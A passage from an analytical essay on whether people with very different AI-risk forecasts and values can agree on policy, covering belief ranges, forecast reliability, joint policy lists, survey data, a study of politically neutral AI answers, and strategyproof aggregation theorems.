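Until someone collects the ranges, we can work out how wide they would have to be to overlap. Suppose each group is a single person whose best guess is the group's reported figure, and that both people in a comparison have ranges extending equally far from their best guesses. The dementia survey gives reason to doubt both assumptions, so the results are a benchmark, not an estimate of anyone's beliefs.

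"Equally far" can mean the same number of percentage points or the same factor applied to the odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, a probability of 20 percent is odds of 0.25, and a factor of 2 in each direction gives odds from 0.125 to 0.5, or probabilities from 11 to 33 percent.

| Event and groups | Best guesses | Points needed each way | Factor needed each way |
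|---|---|---|---|
| Major AI harm by 2050: experts and superforecasters | 62% and 70% | 4 | 1.2 |
| Major AI harm by 2050: experts and public | 62% and 35% | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Major AI harm by 2050: superforecasters and public | 70% and 35% | 17.5 | 2.1 |
| Extinction by 2100: AI experts and superforecasters | 3% and 0.38% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100: concerned and sceptical groups | 20% and 0.12% | 9.9 | 14 |

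Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of major harm by 2050 are close enough that even narrow ranges around them would overlap. The public's estimate is further away. If each group's range were 20 points wide, the median width in the dementia survey, the experts' range would be 52 to 72 percent and the public's 25 to 45 percent, so the two would not overlap. All three groups' ranges would overlap only if they were at least 35 points wide, and most ranges in the dementia survey were narrower than that.

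For existential catastrophe, the two ways of measuring distance give very different impressions. In percentage points, the concerned and sceptical groups are closer together than the superforecasters and the public are on major harm. Ranges extending 10 points either side of each group's best guess would just overlap, but the sceptics would then have to take seriously a risk of 10 percent, more than 80 times their best guess of 0.12 percent. Few people who put a risk at 0.12 percent would regard 10 percent as close.

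Odds are a better measure for such small probabilities. If each group stretched its odds by a factor of 14.4 in both directions (the table rounds this figure), the sceptics' range would run from about 0.008 to 1.7 percent and the concerned group's from 1.7 to 78 percent. One group could also stretch more than the other, as long as the two factors multiply to about 208. If the sceptics multiplied their odds only by 5, reaching 0.6 percent, the concerned group would have to divide theirs by more than 40 to meet them.

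The median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave much closer estimates. If each allowed for being wrong by a factor of 2.8 in either direction, their ranges would meet at about 1.1 percent. That much doubt seems reasonable for an unprecedented event.

But the rule applies to individuals, and comparing medians leaves out the people who disagree most. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the estimates of an AI expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile differed by a factor of at least 100. Each of these two would have to widen their range by a factor of about 10 for the ranges to overlap. A quarter of each group gave estimates at least as extreme, and adding more people can shrink the overlap but not enlarge it.

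People with precise beliefs make this worse. If precise beliefs were as common about AI as they were about dementia, ten people chosen at random would include at least two people with precise beliefs about 99 percent of the time. Society could then give weight to all ten only if everyone with a precise belief had the same one. Ranges that fade gradually from a best guess would not help because, as shown earlier, people with such ranges may need to agree on what is most plausible.

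The intersection rule might therefore work for small groups of experts assessing a well-defined harm in the next few decades. It is unlikely to work for extinction in any group that includes both committed sceptics and seriously worried people. The convex-hull rule would still apply, but it would allow society to use any probability from 0.12 percent to 20 percent, even if each group had no doubts about its own estimate.

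### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using probability estimates for extinction at all, because they think the estimates have no sound basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed many small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI development and its regulation will unfold. Estimates of extinction risk therefore rest on judgement, and they differ by orders of magnitude.

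A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the truth. The other does too, except that it never reports less than 1 percent, which greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. Their reports differ for only one event in a hundred, and their scores differ little even on those events. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, the average difference across all events is about 0.0001. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that, so it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better.

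They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also encourages high estimates. It gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of probabilities has a reason to report one near the top.

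This criticism applies most strongly to a single figure such as 10 percent, so a natural reply is to ask for a range instead. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) lists interval probabilities among the methods that risk scientists have suggested for uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a forecaster's true belief about extinction tends to be a wide range. A belief set can represent that range without giving policymakers a false impression of precision.

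A wide range of probabilities does not improve the evidence, though. Its endpoints still have to be justified, and the choice of policy may depend on them. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that would cost 500. If the catastrophe has probability p, the safeguard's net value is 500p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 0.2 percent. Someone whose range is 0.5 to 20 percent unambiguously prefers the safeguard, while someone whose range is 0.01 to 20 percent has no unambiguous preference. We have no more data for choosing between 0.01 and 0.5 percent as the lower endpoint than we had for choosing a single probability.

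Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This is close to requiring an unambiguous preference over a range that starts near zero. The safeguard fails their test because it does only harm at p = 0. But going without the safeguard is not robust either, since it has an expected loss of 99 units at p = 20 percent, so the range rules out neither option.

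Narayanan and Kapoor resolve such cases by adding the principle that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. This works like Bewley's inertia, with unrestricted development as the status quo. It may be a good rule for a liberal state, but it is a judgement about who should bear the risk of error, and someone who would have to live with the catastrophe could reasonably want developers to bear the burden of proof instead.

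## Do people who disagree about AI risk agree on what to do?

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates of AI risk, and they have worked with people whose forecasts differ greatly from theirs to find some. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they predict that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In the same month Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people.

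*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk magazine in November 2025, lists what the two teams agree on. It grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

To tell whether this agreement is robust or spurious, we need to know why each team supports the policies. Nobody has asked the two teams for their belief sets, so we have to judge from the reasons they give.

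### One list of policies, two forecasts

Both teams use *strong AGI* to mean AI systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. The AI 2027 team thinks such systems will more likely than not arrive within a decade. When the article appeared, the median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They doubt that a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think its development would need feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace.

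The two teams still endorse the same six policies:

| Shared policy | Where the teams still differ |
|---|---|
| Fund research on alignment (making AI systems act on human values), and develop controls that work without it | The AI 2027 team expects other controls to fail against superhuman systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think those controls will help manage AI's effects. |
| Keep current AI systems from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions | The AI 2027 team might hand over some responsibilities later, after rigorous proof of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a human job. |
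| Require transparency and independent audits | None stated |
| Build technical expertise in government | None stated |
| Encourage the use of AI across the economy | They disagree about how soon far more powerful AI will follow. |
| Prevent companies from rapidly improving AI in secret | The AI 2027 team expects automated research to cause an explosion in capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data. |

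The proposals on transparency are the most specific. Both teams want to require developers of the most advanced systems to disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to evaluate those systems during and at the end of training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers.

If the two teams have the same tastes, their agreement is not spurious. Each team would still support the agreed policy after adopting the other's forecast, because the other team already supports it under that forecast. So we need to know whether their tastes are the same.

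The two teams seem to have similar values. Both want the benefits of AI and want to avoid a catastrophe, and most of their stated differences are about what will happen. One difference looks like a matter of values. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs, and the joint article doesn't commit the AI 2027 team to that principle. This could divide them over a ban on training larger systems. It matters less for audits, which Narayanan and Kapoor support even under their own forecast.

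The two teams' stated reasons for transparency also don't conflict. Secrecy hinders oversight whether automated research leads to an explosion or to a bottleneck, and Asterisk's contributors describe transparency as useful even if strong AGI never arrives. If that is right, transparency is better than secrecy in every state, and therefore under any probabilities assigned to those states. The agreement on transparency is then robust, because it doesn't depend on which team is right.

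The agreement on critical systems is more fragile because it covers only current AI. In 2025 both teams thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team only barely did. Neither would have been very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of that year. Their near-term policies therefore depend partly on near-term beliefs they share. Once a system passes rigorous safety tests, the AI 2027 team may be ready to give it responsibilities that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep.

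The teams might even have compatible beliefs about the longer term. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. The AI 2027 team's median dates leave a substantial chance that strong AGI takes longer than a decade. But neither team has stated a range, so we can't check for an overlap.

The list does not include a pause, a licensing scheme or a limit on the size of AI systems. The contributors set out to write down what they agree on, so we can infer little from the list's length about how many policies they would dispute.

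### Robust for Europe, or robust for everyone?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started from scenarios instead of from people. Its report *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty policies that are meant to strengthen Europe's position in all of five possible futures:

- **Plateau:** AI improves with diminishing returns and spreads gradually.
- **Big AI:** A few firms control the most capable systems.
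- **Arms Race:** AI becomes a main area of competition between the United States and China.
- **Diplomacy:** An accident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to coordinate.
- **Takeoff:** AI systems fully automate their own research and development.

Evaluators rated more than forty policies for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across five scenarios, and each chose a top ten. CFG kept twenty policies that did well in all five scenarios, giving extra weight to those that evaluators were confident about and voted for. CFG flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in some scenario.

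Two of the twenty closely match the joint article: hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, and funding basic research on AI safety. Others are more distinctly European, such as special zones for computing infrastructure, a high-security data centre, and a "CERN for AI" that would train its own advanced models.

A policy that beats inaction in all five scenarios also beats it under every probability distribution over them, because its expected advantage is a weighted average of five positive numbers. This test is demanding, but it addresses only one evaluator's uncertainty. Several people did the scoring, but they all judged what would be good for Europe, so in the theory's terms they applied one utility function across a large belief set.

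Establishing unanimity would require repeating the exercise for everyone else whose interests count. One of CFG's policies would give Europe more leverage over the supply of semiconductors. The American and Chinese governments might be worse off under that policy in all five scenarios, in which case their opposition would be as robust as CFG's support.

Europeans can disagree about a robust policy for reasons that no forecast of AI progress would remove. CFG considers a unified capital market valuable in every scenario and gives it the highest rating for urgency but the lowest for political tractability. Member states would have to harmonise insolvency laws and financial supervision that they have long run in their own ways.

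CFG also warns governments not to pick single items from the list, because some depend on others. A CERN for AI, for example, would need the computing power that the special zones are supposed to supply. People who want the CERN for AI only if the zones go ahead do not have a robust preference for it alone. The acts to compare are therefore whole packages, and people who like different parts of a package may disagree about the whole.

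### Shared aims and rival strategies

Robust policies are harder to find in debates about national strategy towards AGI. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview with Jim Mitre of the American research organisation RAND, gives two examples. A crash programme like the Manhattan Project could give the United States the lead but might provoke China into a race and make the world less stable. A moratorium would guard against an AI system escaping human control but might let another country get ahead and turn the technology into a weapon. Someone who takes both dangers seriously and can't say which is more likely has no unambiguous preference between the two strategies.

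Chessen's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) extends this criticism to seven typical strategies, including moratorium, deterrence and acceleration. He argues that each relies on unresolved assumptions, and that a country that commits too early or too late loses options. He recommends that the United States secure its geopolitical advantage while preserving humanity's survival and agency. Like CFG's list, this recommendation is meant to be robust for only one party, and China is unlikely to welcome the goal of US geopolitical advantage.

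His RAND colleagues Predd, Baker and others (2026) have looked for common ground in people's aims. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, they argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way for people and AI to coexist that leaves people with meaningful agency, and a global security architecture that keeps rival powers stable enough to build that coexistence. Introducing a Chinese translation of the report for a centre at Fudan University, Yuan (2026) describes a debate between one camp that insists on rapid progress and another that sees AI as an existential threat. Yuan was most struck by the report's claim that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures that take away their capacity for self-determination.

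The convex-hull rule requires a pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, and this agreement about outcomes provides one: a future in which both countries keep control of their own affairs, and one in which neither does.

However, a shared ranking of two outcomes doesn't select a policy. In other possible futures, only one of the countries keeps its self-determination, and the two governments would rank those in opposite ways. Even if both cared only about avoiding the joint loss, one might expect a treaty to prevent it and the other might expect the treaty to fail. Predd and colleagues hope to turn polarised debates into concrete strategies, but these disagreements would return at that stage.

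### One demand, several motives

The comments Americans sent to the White House in early 2025 contain an agreement that may be spurious. The government had asked for advice on its AI Action Plan and published 10,068 responses. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) is based on a close reading of 45 responses and a classification of all 10,068 by a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model labelled each response with a type of organisation and up to two of six worldviews, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". In a preliminary check, labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo matched Gemini's for about 99 percent of organisation types and about 85 percent of worldviews.

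The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 comments from large technology firms, 249 from smaller technology firms and venture capital investors, and 9,318 from "civil society", which here includes private individuals and companies outside the technology sector.

Large technology firms and venture capital investors both wanted federal law to override state laws on AI. According to Carvão and colleagues, the large firms wanted scale and certainty, while the investors wanted to make it easier for start-ups to enter the market. One set of rules could save both groups the cost of complying with fifty different state sets, so their different motives alone don't make the agreement spurious.

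But federal rules could take many forms. Amazon asked for risk-based practices developed together with federal agencies. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that complex compliance regimes would deter smaller companies. If each group expected Congress to replace the state laws with the rules it preferred, at least one of them was wrong, and their agreement could end as soon as somebody drafted the bill. The comments record what the groups wanted but not what they expected Congress to do, so we can't tell whether this was the case.

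Industry and civil society agreed on even less, and Carvão and colleagues call their agreement limited and "mostly rhetorical". Both groups asked for safe AI, but companies generally meant technical standards that they would adopt voluntarily, while civil rights groups meant audits for bias and legal remedies for people whom AI systems harm. They openly disagreed about state laws, since civil society groups tended to welcome local experiments. In the theory, an act specifies what would happen to each person in each state of the world. "Safe AI" doesn't specify this, so a shared wish for it is not yet an agreement to which a Pareto principle could apply.

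The filtering makes the comments less suitable for a test of unanimity. One person whose comment was discarded wrote that AI had no place in America's future. Leaving this out was reasonable for a study of policy proposals, but a test of unanimity needs to include people who object to AI altogether. The respondents also chose to write in, so they were not a representative sample of Americans.

### Do people disagree about facts or values?

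If most disputes about AI came from different forecasts, the parties could have much the same tastes, and even the undemanding common-taste principle would protect many of their agreements. The blogger thezvi holds in *The Three AI Pills* that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) reports that experts disagree about the speed of progress and the risks, but also about whether that speed is desirable, which is at least partly a matter of taste.

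A survey of elected officials gives some evidence for the second view. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The polling organisation CivicPulse drew random samples from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The officials said what effects they expected from AI between 2025 and 2050, and whether various federal policies would benefit the country.

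On most questions, Democrats and Republicans expected AI to have similar effects. Across the whole sample, 83 percent expected more surveillance and 69 percent more misinformation. The parties differed much more on policy, with Democrats more favourable to almost every kind of intervention. In 2022, 75 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans thought the government should regulate AI. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the figures were 84 and 68 percent, so the gap had halved.

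When officials make similar forecasts about AI but prefer different policies, the disagreement may reflect different tastes, but it could also reflect different beliefs about what the policies would do. A Republican and a Democrat could expect the same amount of misinformation, dislike it equally, and disagree about whether a federal agency would reduce it or make it worse. The survey's questions about AI's effects would not detect this difference in beliefs about government. To distinguish it from a difference in tastes, researchers would have to ask what each official expects a particular policy to achieve.

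### Agreement about what AI systems should say

Developers face a smaller version of the same problem when they decide how an AI system should answer political questions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an answer is neutral when people on opposing sides approve of it equally and no other answer would get higher equal approval.

The study covered 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration, with ten questions from Reddit users on each. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly slanted towards one side. Each question had eight answers. Five were the default answers of different AI models. GPT 5.4 was instructed to write the other three: one for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side's perspective and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

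The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each read one answer on each of four issues without knowing which model had written it. They also gave their own position on each issue and rated seven statements about each answer, such as "This AI response is fair", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The main results use only the 29,736 ratings of the statement "I approve of this AI response", which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

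An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The *maximum equal approval point* is the answer on the frontier for which the two sides' approval is closest. These are some of the average scores across the 20 issues:

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
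| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and was the maximum equal approval point for 12. No other type of answer was the maximum equal approval point for more than three issues. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, so people who disagree strongly about abortion or guns can still approve of the same text.

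Being on the frontier is a much weaker condition than being everyone's first choice. On average, each side gave its highest score to the answer arguing for its own position. Both sides scored the balanced answer above Grok's default, so unanimity between the two groups favours it over Grok's. They disagreed about whether it was better than GPT's default, which was also on the frontier for 15 issues. To choose between those two, Stray and colleagues also have to require equal approval. The frontier is drawn from only the eight kinds of answer they tested, and a better-written ninth might displace the balanced one.

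Finding the answer that both sides approve of equally is difficult because they may use the approval scale differently. Suppose conservatives are more reluctant than liberals to tick "strongly agree", even when they are equally pleased. Correcting for this would raise all the conservative scores and could change which answer has equal approval, even though neither side had changed its ranking. The frontier would stay the same, because it depends only on how each side ranks the answers.

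The averages also don't show that some people reject the idea of balance. On abortion, conservative approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the answer that took the conservative side. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers objected that there were not two sides to consider.

We can't tell from approval ratings whether people agree because of their tastes or because of their beliefs. A supporter of gun control might approve of the balanced answer because she likes to see both cases stated fairly, or because she expects undecided readers to find her side's paragraph more convincing. If an opponent approves because he expects those readers to find his side's paragraph more convincing, their agreement is spurious, like that of two firms that both expect to win a race.

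Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values, but participants' responses also involve beliefs. After reading an answer about the minimum wage, one participant wrote, "It can hurt people as well", which is a belief about the policy's effects. The other statements don't help to separate values from beliefs, because ratings of fairness, bias and approval rose and fell together. A follow-up could ask participants how they expect an answer to influence other readers, and whether they would still approve of it if it had the opposite influence.

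I suspect that spurious agreement is less common here than in disputes over policy. The participants could read the whole answer, so they didn't have to predict what it would contain. If they rated the text itself, as many probably did, they got what they approved of.

### What happens when a policy has a price?

A sceptic could say that people with opposing views agree only on measures that are vague or require little sacrifice. There is good reason to expect this, even among people who want exactly the same things.

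The figures in this example are invented. Suppose both teams behind the joint article value audits, before costs, at 1 unit if AI remains a normal technology and at 20 units if strong AGI arrives within ten years. If the audits cost c units and the probability of strong AGI within ten years is s, the audits' expected net value is 1 + 19s − c. Suppose also that Narayanan and Kapoor put s between 0.01 and 0.10, and the AI 2027 team puts it between 0.50 and 0.90.

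| Cost of the audits | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI 2027 team |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.19 | Support | Support |
| 1.19 to 2.9 | No unambiguous preference | Support |
| 2.9 to 10.5 | Oppose | Support |
| 10.5 to 18.1 | Oppose | No unambiguous preference |
| Above 18.1 | Oppose | Oppose |

At a cost of 1, the teams agree at every probability that either finds plausible. At a cost of 3, they are firmly opposed, although neither has changed its views. An agreement that doesn't specify a cost therefore might not hold once one is specified.

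The survey of local officials has the nearest thing to real data. These are the shares who agreed that each policy would benefit the country, with both years combined:

| Policy | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80% |
| Retraining for workers at risk of losing their jobs to automation | 76% |
| Regulation that ensures AI systems are safe, robust and fair | 72% |
| Stronger antitrust policy | 58% |
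| Stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions | 55% |
| Audits for bias in AI used for hiring | 52% |
| Universal basic income | 24% |

Retraining and universal basic income both respond to job losses, but universal basic income, which is far more expensive, had less than a third of the support that retraining had, and 58 percent of officials opposed it. The two policies differ in more than price, though. Many people object on principle to paying adults who don't work, and they might still object if universal basic income cost no more than retraining. Hatz and colleagues did not properly test the effect of price, because they did not offer the same policy at different prices.

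Support also seems to fall when a proposal is more specific. Regulation to ensure that systems are safe, robust and fair was 20 points more popular than audits for bias in hiring, which would be one way to pursue that goal. The comparison favors the general proposal because the word "ensure" assumes that the regulation works, so officials who doubt that regulators would succeed had no reason to say so. More officials opposed than supported a ban on police use of facial recognition. Such a ban would need little public spending, so a policy can also lose support because it forbids something specific that people value.

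Some officials who didn't support a policy were neutral rather than opposed. On 10 of the 16 policy questions, at least a fifth of officials chose the neutral answer. These questions had no "don't know" option, so the neutral group may include both people who were indifferent and people who couldn't decide.

The sceptic's charge is therefore only partly fair to the joint article. A legislature could write protection for whistleblowers or a duty to hire independent auditors into law, so these proposals are not empty. But the article doesn't specify which developers the duty would cover, who would choose the auditors, or what would happen to a company that failed an audit. Settling each of these details would add costs, and the two teams' forecasts would then matter.

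Cheap measures can still be valuable if they produce evidence. The two teams are working together on metrics that would show early which forecast is closer to the truth. Each team may expect the results to support its own view, but that doesn't make the agreement spurious, because each would still want to know if it was wrong. In the example, audits that cost 3 are worthwhile when s is above about 0.105. Both teams would support the audits if the evidence moved Narayanan and Kapoor's whole range above that figure, and both would reject them if it moved the AI 2027 team's range below it.

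## Which assumptions fail when real groups use the rule?

In the audit example, both teams' ranges and payoffs were known, so checking for agreement took only arithmetic. A real group has to get this information from people who care about the result. It also has to decide how much each person counts, which possibilities to consider and who belongs to the group. New evidence may arrive before the group has finished.

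### Honest reporting

In the climate example, France's range for warming of 4°C is 10 to 50 percent and Britain's is 40 to 60 percent. Suppose the European Commission can build coastal defences, which have no effect on the warming. If p is the probability of the warming, the defences are worth p − 0.55 to France and p − 0.35 to Britain. France therefore opposes the defences across its whole range, and Britain supports them across its own. If both countries count equally, the defences are worth 2p − 0.90 in total, so they are worth building only if p is above 45 percent.

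The Commission can see only what the governments report. Under the intersection rule, small changes to those reports decide the outcome:

| France reports | Britain reports | Commission's range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–50% | 40–60% | 40–50% | Undecided |
| 10–40% | 40–60% | 40% only | Defences rejected |
| 10–30% | 40–60% | None | One government must lose its weight |
| 10–50% | 46–60% | 46–50% | Defences approved |
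| 10–40% | 46–60% | None | One government must lose its weight |

France gains by cutting ten points off the top of its range, but it risks losing all influence if it cuts twenty. Britain has the same temptation to cut the bottom of its range. If both do so, their reported ranges no longer overlap, even though their real beliefs are compatible. Which government has more reason to lie depends on what the Commission does when it is undecided. If it builds nothing, Britain has more reason to lie than France.

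The convex-hull rule removes this temptation, because France cannot exclude Britain's 60 percent by narrowing its own range. But it creates the opposite temptation for anyone who likes the current policy, which is to claim a range so wide that no alternative is better across all of it.

People may exaggerate their beliefs even if they all want the same thing. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) studies a group whose members share a logarithmic utility function and invest their common wealth according to an aggregate of their reported beliefs. In a simple version with two states and equal prices, the best share of wealth to bet on the first state equals that state's probability. Suppose Ann thinks the probability is 0.60, Bob thinks it is 0.55, and the group averages their reports. Ann can move the average from 0.575 to her own 0.60 by reporting 0.65. Bob then has a reason to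 report less than he believes, and Ann to report still more. This ends when Ann reports 1 and Bob reports 0.10. The average is then 0.55, as Bob wanted, and Ann can't raise it further.

Taking the median report would stop this contest. Someone whose belief is above the median can move the median only by reporting a number below it, which takes it further from their belief. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) builds on medians of this kind, but proves that some stronger guarantees of honesty would make one expert a dictator. Medians help only when people want the group's belief to be close to their own, whereas France just wants the Commission to reject the defences.

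The Commission could also pay the governments for accuracy. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) explains why a forecaster with a stake in the decision can still gain from a small lie. The benefit of influencing the decision grows in proportion to the lie, while the penalty for a very small lie is close to zero. Suppose a lie of size d brings a benefit of d and a penalty of 10d². The best lie is then 0.05, or five percentage points, which is enough for France to have the defences rejected. If the penalty were ten times as large, the best lie would still be half a percentage point.

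Honest ranges are harder to reward than honest single probabilities, even when the forecaster has no stake. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* proves that no scoring rule can make people strictly prefer reporting their true range to reporting any other. As with policies, one report may score better than another at one plausible probability and worse at a different one, so the person doesn't clearly prefer the honest report.

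Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, examined every procedure that turns people's reported beliefs and tastes into a choice of policy. They require a procedure to be *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can ever gain by misreporting either, and unanimous in the weak sense that a policy must win if it is everyone's first choice.

In their example, Ann and Bob sit on a city council that has to choose a site for an airport, and they let the choice depend on a race between two horses. Ann names the horse she thinks is more likely to win. If that horse wins, the airport goes to her favourite site, and otherwise it goes to Bob's. Ann has no reason to lie, because she wants her site attached to the horse more likely to win. Bob's beliefs play no part, so he has no reason to lie either.

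Bahel and Sprumont prove that every strategyproof and unanimous procedure resembles this one. In every state, the result must be some person's favourite outcome, and it can depend on the preferences of at most two people. A compromise that everyone ranks second can therefore never win. If the procedure must also satisfy the standard Pareto principle, one person has to be a dictator.

The theorem assumes precise beliefs, but allowing people to report ranges would not help. A procedure that is strategyproof for people who report ranges must also be strategyproof for people whose range is a single point, and the theorem already covers them. However, the theorem does not cover the AI release decision, because it requires that society be able to choose the outcome in each state separately. Nobody can arrange to release the system if it is sound and wait if it is flawed. Bahel and Sprumont exclude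 insurance for the same reason, since a couple can't pay for a policy only in the years when their house burns down.

Ann and Bob's procedure also treats them differently. Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, requires procedures to ignore people's names, which is impossible unless unanimity is weakened further. The remaining procedures can choose between at most two outcomes in each state. In one of them, ten friends planning a reunion on a day that may be sunny or cloudy vote on whether to go to the beach or an amusement park. If at least seven prefer the beach, they go there whatever the weather, and if at most three do, they go to the park. If four to six prefer the beach, they vote again on whether to go to the beach if it's cloudy and the park if it's sunny, or the reverse. The second vote makes some use of their beliefs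 about the weather, but nobody states a probability.

For a choice between two policies, an ordinary majority vote is therefore hard to improve on, though the group gives up trying to learn people's ranges. If a group wants to use the ranges, the best protection is probably to collect preferences and probabilities separately. Everyone affected can say what they want, while the probabilities come from people who gain nothing from the decision and who have to show evidence for both ends of their range. France could then no longer drop the values between 40 and 50 percent without giving a reason. But the group would also no longer respect France's belief merely because France holds it, and that respect was part of the appeal of the unambiguous Pareto principle.

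### Agreed taste weights

The theorems of Danan and colleagues leave the taste weights open, and the choice of weights affects the original release decision. Let w be the developer's weight divided by the public's. As shown earlier, staged release no longer dominates full release once w is above about 1.8, and both are then undominated. But no weights can make full release better throughout the shared range of 0.05 to 0.15 for the probability of a flaw, because both parties prefer staged release when that probability is above 0.10.

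The threshold of 1.8 depends on the arbitrary scales of the two parties' utilities. Halving all of the public's utilities would lower it to about 0.9. Sceptics about comparing utilities between people conclude that the ratio has no factual basis. People's choices show how they rank gambles, but not whether the developer's loss or the public's is greater.

Harsanyi thought that we can make such comparisons by being impartial. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* quotes his proposal that we judge a society as if we had an equal chance of being any of its members. It also quotes the philosopher Brian Barry, who thought nobody had given an adequate reason to equate moral judgements with choices made in that position. Moreover, people who imagine being the developer after a failed release, and then a member of the public harmed by it, still have to judge which would be worse, and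 the thought experiment gives them no method for doing so.

Brandl avoids this judgement by rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, as Dhillon and Mertens had done for cases with known odds. This makes w equal to the range of the public's utilities, from worst outcome to best, divided by the range of the developer's. In the payoff table w is 2, so this apparently neutral procedure makes full release a possible choice again.

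The result also depends on outcomes that none of the three policies could produce:

| Possible outcomes | Developer's span | Public's span | Value of w | Is full release undominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the payoff table | 50 | 100 | 2 | Yes |
| Also one worth −90 to the developer | 100 | 100 | 1 | No |
| Also one worth −196 to the public | 50 | 200 | 4 | Yes |

In the last row, the possibility of a worse disaster for the public makes every smaller loss to the public count for less, which seems backwards. The result also depends on how many people we count. If the public consisted of two people with the same tastes instead of one, each with their own rescaled utility, w would fall from 2 to 1 and staged release would win. Brandl's axioms treat all individuals alike, but they don't determine whether "the public" is one individual or millions.

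I doubt any formula will settle the weights, but a group can still find out how much its decision depends on them. In the release decision, staged release beats waiting at every possible weight, and full release is never clearly best. The parties need to argue about the weights only if they want to know whether full release should stay on the list, and even then only about whether w is above 1.8.

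### A shared list of possibilities

Danan and colleagues let people disagree as much as they like about the probabilities of states, but assume that everyone accepts the same finite list of states and knows the outcome of every act in each one.

Suppose the public thinks of a third state, in which the system is sound but criminals steal a copy of it. The public puts the probability of theft between 2 and 10 percent, and the developer has never thought about it. If the group records the developer's probability as zero, the two belief sets no longer overlap, and the intersection rule excludes one of the parties. If the public's range were 0 to 10 percent instead, society would have to use zero, and the developer's failure to imagine a theft would have the same effect as proof that none could happen.

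This is easy to correct once the developer has heard that theft is possible. A developer with no view about theft could accept any probability for it and keep its old range for a flaw in the cases without theft. Society would then use the public's range for theft. Economists use the term *reverse Bayesianism* for adding a new possibility while keeping the relative odds of the old ones unchanged. This is reasonable unless the new possibility is also evidence about the old ones, as it would be if a careless developer were likely to have both poor security and flawed systems.

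But the agreement itself may not survive once theft is added to the list. At p = 0.30, the public gained only 0.3 from staged release compared with waiting. If the public would lose 6 units from theft under staged release, as it does from a flaw, that gain disappears once the probability of theft exceeds about 5 percent.

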